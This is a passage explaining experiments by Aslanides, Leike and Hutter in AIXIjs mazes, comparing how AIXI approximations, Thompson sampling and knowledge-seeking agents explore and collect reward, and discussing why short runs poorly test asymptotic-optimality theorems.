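MC-AIXI approximates only AIXI. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) compared several agents in a 10-by-10 maze, using the software Aslanides had developed for *AIXIjs*. The agents started in the top left corner and could sense only whether the neighbouring tiles were walls. One tile was a dispenser that gave a reward of 100 with probability 0.75. Moving onto an ordinary tile gave a reward of −1, and hitting a wall gave −10.

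In the simpler model class, the agents knew the layout of the maze but not the location of the dispenser, and assigned equal probability to every possible location. They planned six steps ahead with a discount of 0.99 and 600 simulations per decision. The results are averages over 50 runs, typically of 200 steps each.

Thompson sampling did worse than AIXI, even though it has an asymptotic guarantee that AIXI lacks. In *AIXIjs*, none of the 50 Thompson sampling runs found the dispenser in the first 50 steps. Aslanides and colleagues give two reasons:

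- **Waiting on empty tiles.** When the agent draws a model, its plan is to walk to the tile where that model places the dispenser and stay there for a whole planning horizon. This wastes time, since a real dispenser has only a 1 in 16 chance of giving nothing twice in a row.
- **Limited planning.** If the drawn model places the dispenser more than six steps away, the planner sees no reward within reach and the agent does nothing useful. Even without walls, only 28 of the 100 tiles are within six steps of the starting corner.

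AIXI plans with all the models at once, so it keeps moving towards tiles it hasn't checked. This takes more computation than planning with a single model, as Thompson sampling does. When Aslanides and colleagues gave both agents 100 milliseconds per action and a ten-step horizon, the gap between them narrowed. Thompson sampling also did better than Q-learning with random exploration, a standard method that learns the value of each action directly.

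In a larger maze with several dispensers, AIXI settled for an inferior one and never found the best. The agents in that maze used a second model class, which also leaves the layout uncertain. The two reports differ on how this class affects AIXI in the smaller maze. In *AIXIjs*, AIXI received less reward with this class because it kept exploring after it had found the only dispenser. Aslanides and colleagues report that it performed significantly better because the extra exploration made it less likely to get stuck.

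The knowledge-seeking agents behaved largely as the theory predicts. When the maze contained a tile that produced random observations, the entropy-seeking agents stayed on it, while the information-seeking agent kept exploring. With the second model class, the information-seeking agent had explored more than 90% of the maze by step 440 and ignored the dispenser.

The entropy-seeking agents in *AIXIjs* collected significantly more reward than AIXI, although they weren't designed to seek it, and this result remained unexplained. The dispenser's random rewards don't explain the difference. They make observations unpredictable, which would give the entropy-seeking agents a reason to stay once they had found the dispenser, but AIXI has an even stronger reason to stay.

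Aslanides and colleagues describe BayesExp but report no runs of it. Cohen and colleagues later included it in their test of Mentee, and BayesExp explored until it fell into a trap.

### What a short run can reveal about a limit

The Thompson sampling agent in the theorem follows each sampled model for an effective horizon, which is 459 steps with a discount of 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01. The agent tested in the maze instead followed each model for its planning horizon of six steps, which covers only about 6% of the discount weight. *AIXIjs* notes that the effective horizon is essential to the proofs but too long for the planner.

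Planning errors can also hide differences between the agents. AIXI did worse when the dispenser always gave a reward than when it gave one 75% of the time, even though the reliable dispenser is easier to identify. Aslanides and colleagues explain that AIXI ruled out models so quickly that few of the remaining ones placed the dispenser nearby, which left its short-horizon planner with little to guide it.

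Even a perfectly implemented agent could be asymptotically optimal and still lose every test that is practical to run. Suppose one agent's gap at step t is 1/log₂ t and another's is always 0.04. Only the first is strongly asymptotically optimal, but the second has the smaller gap until about step 34 million. At the speed of *AIXIjs*, about 20 steps per second, reaching that step would take 19 days.

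The maze was also a poor test of AIXI's main weakness. AIXI fails when a false belief makes it expect to lose too much reward by exploring, but in this maze a wrong turn lost little reward and any unchecked tile might have held the dispenser. The maze also had no traps, so the agents that explored more did not risk permanent loss.

More recent experiments, such as the 2026 tests of AIQI by Kim and Lee, have also used small tasks.

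Experiments can test a theorem more directly if it limits the number of bad steps, as the theorem for the 2014 version of BayesExp does with 95% confidence. If an implementation exceeded that limit in well over 5% of a large number of runs, the proof or the program would have to contain an error.
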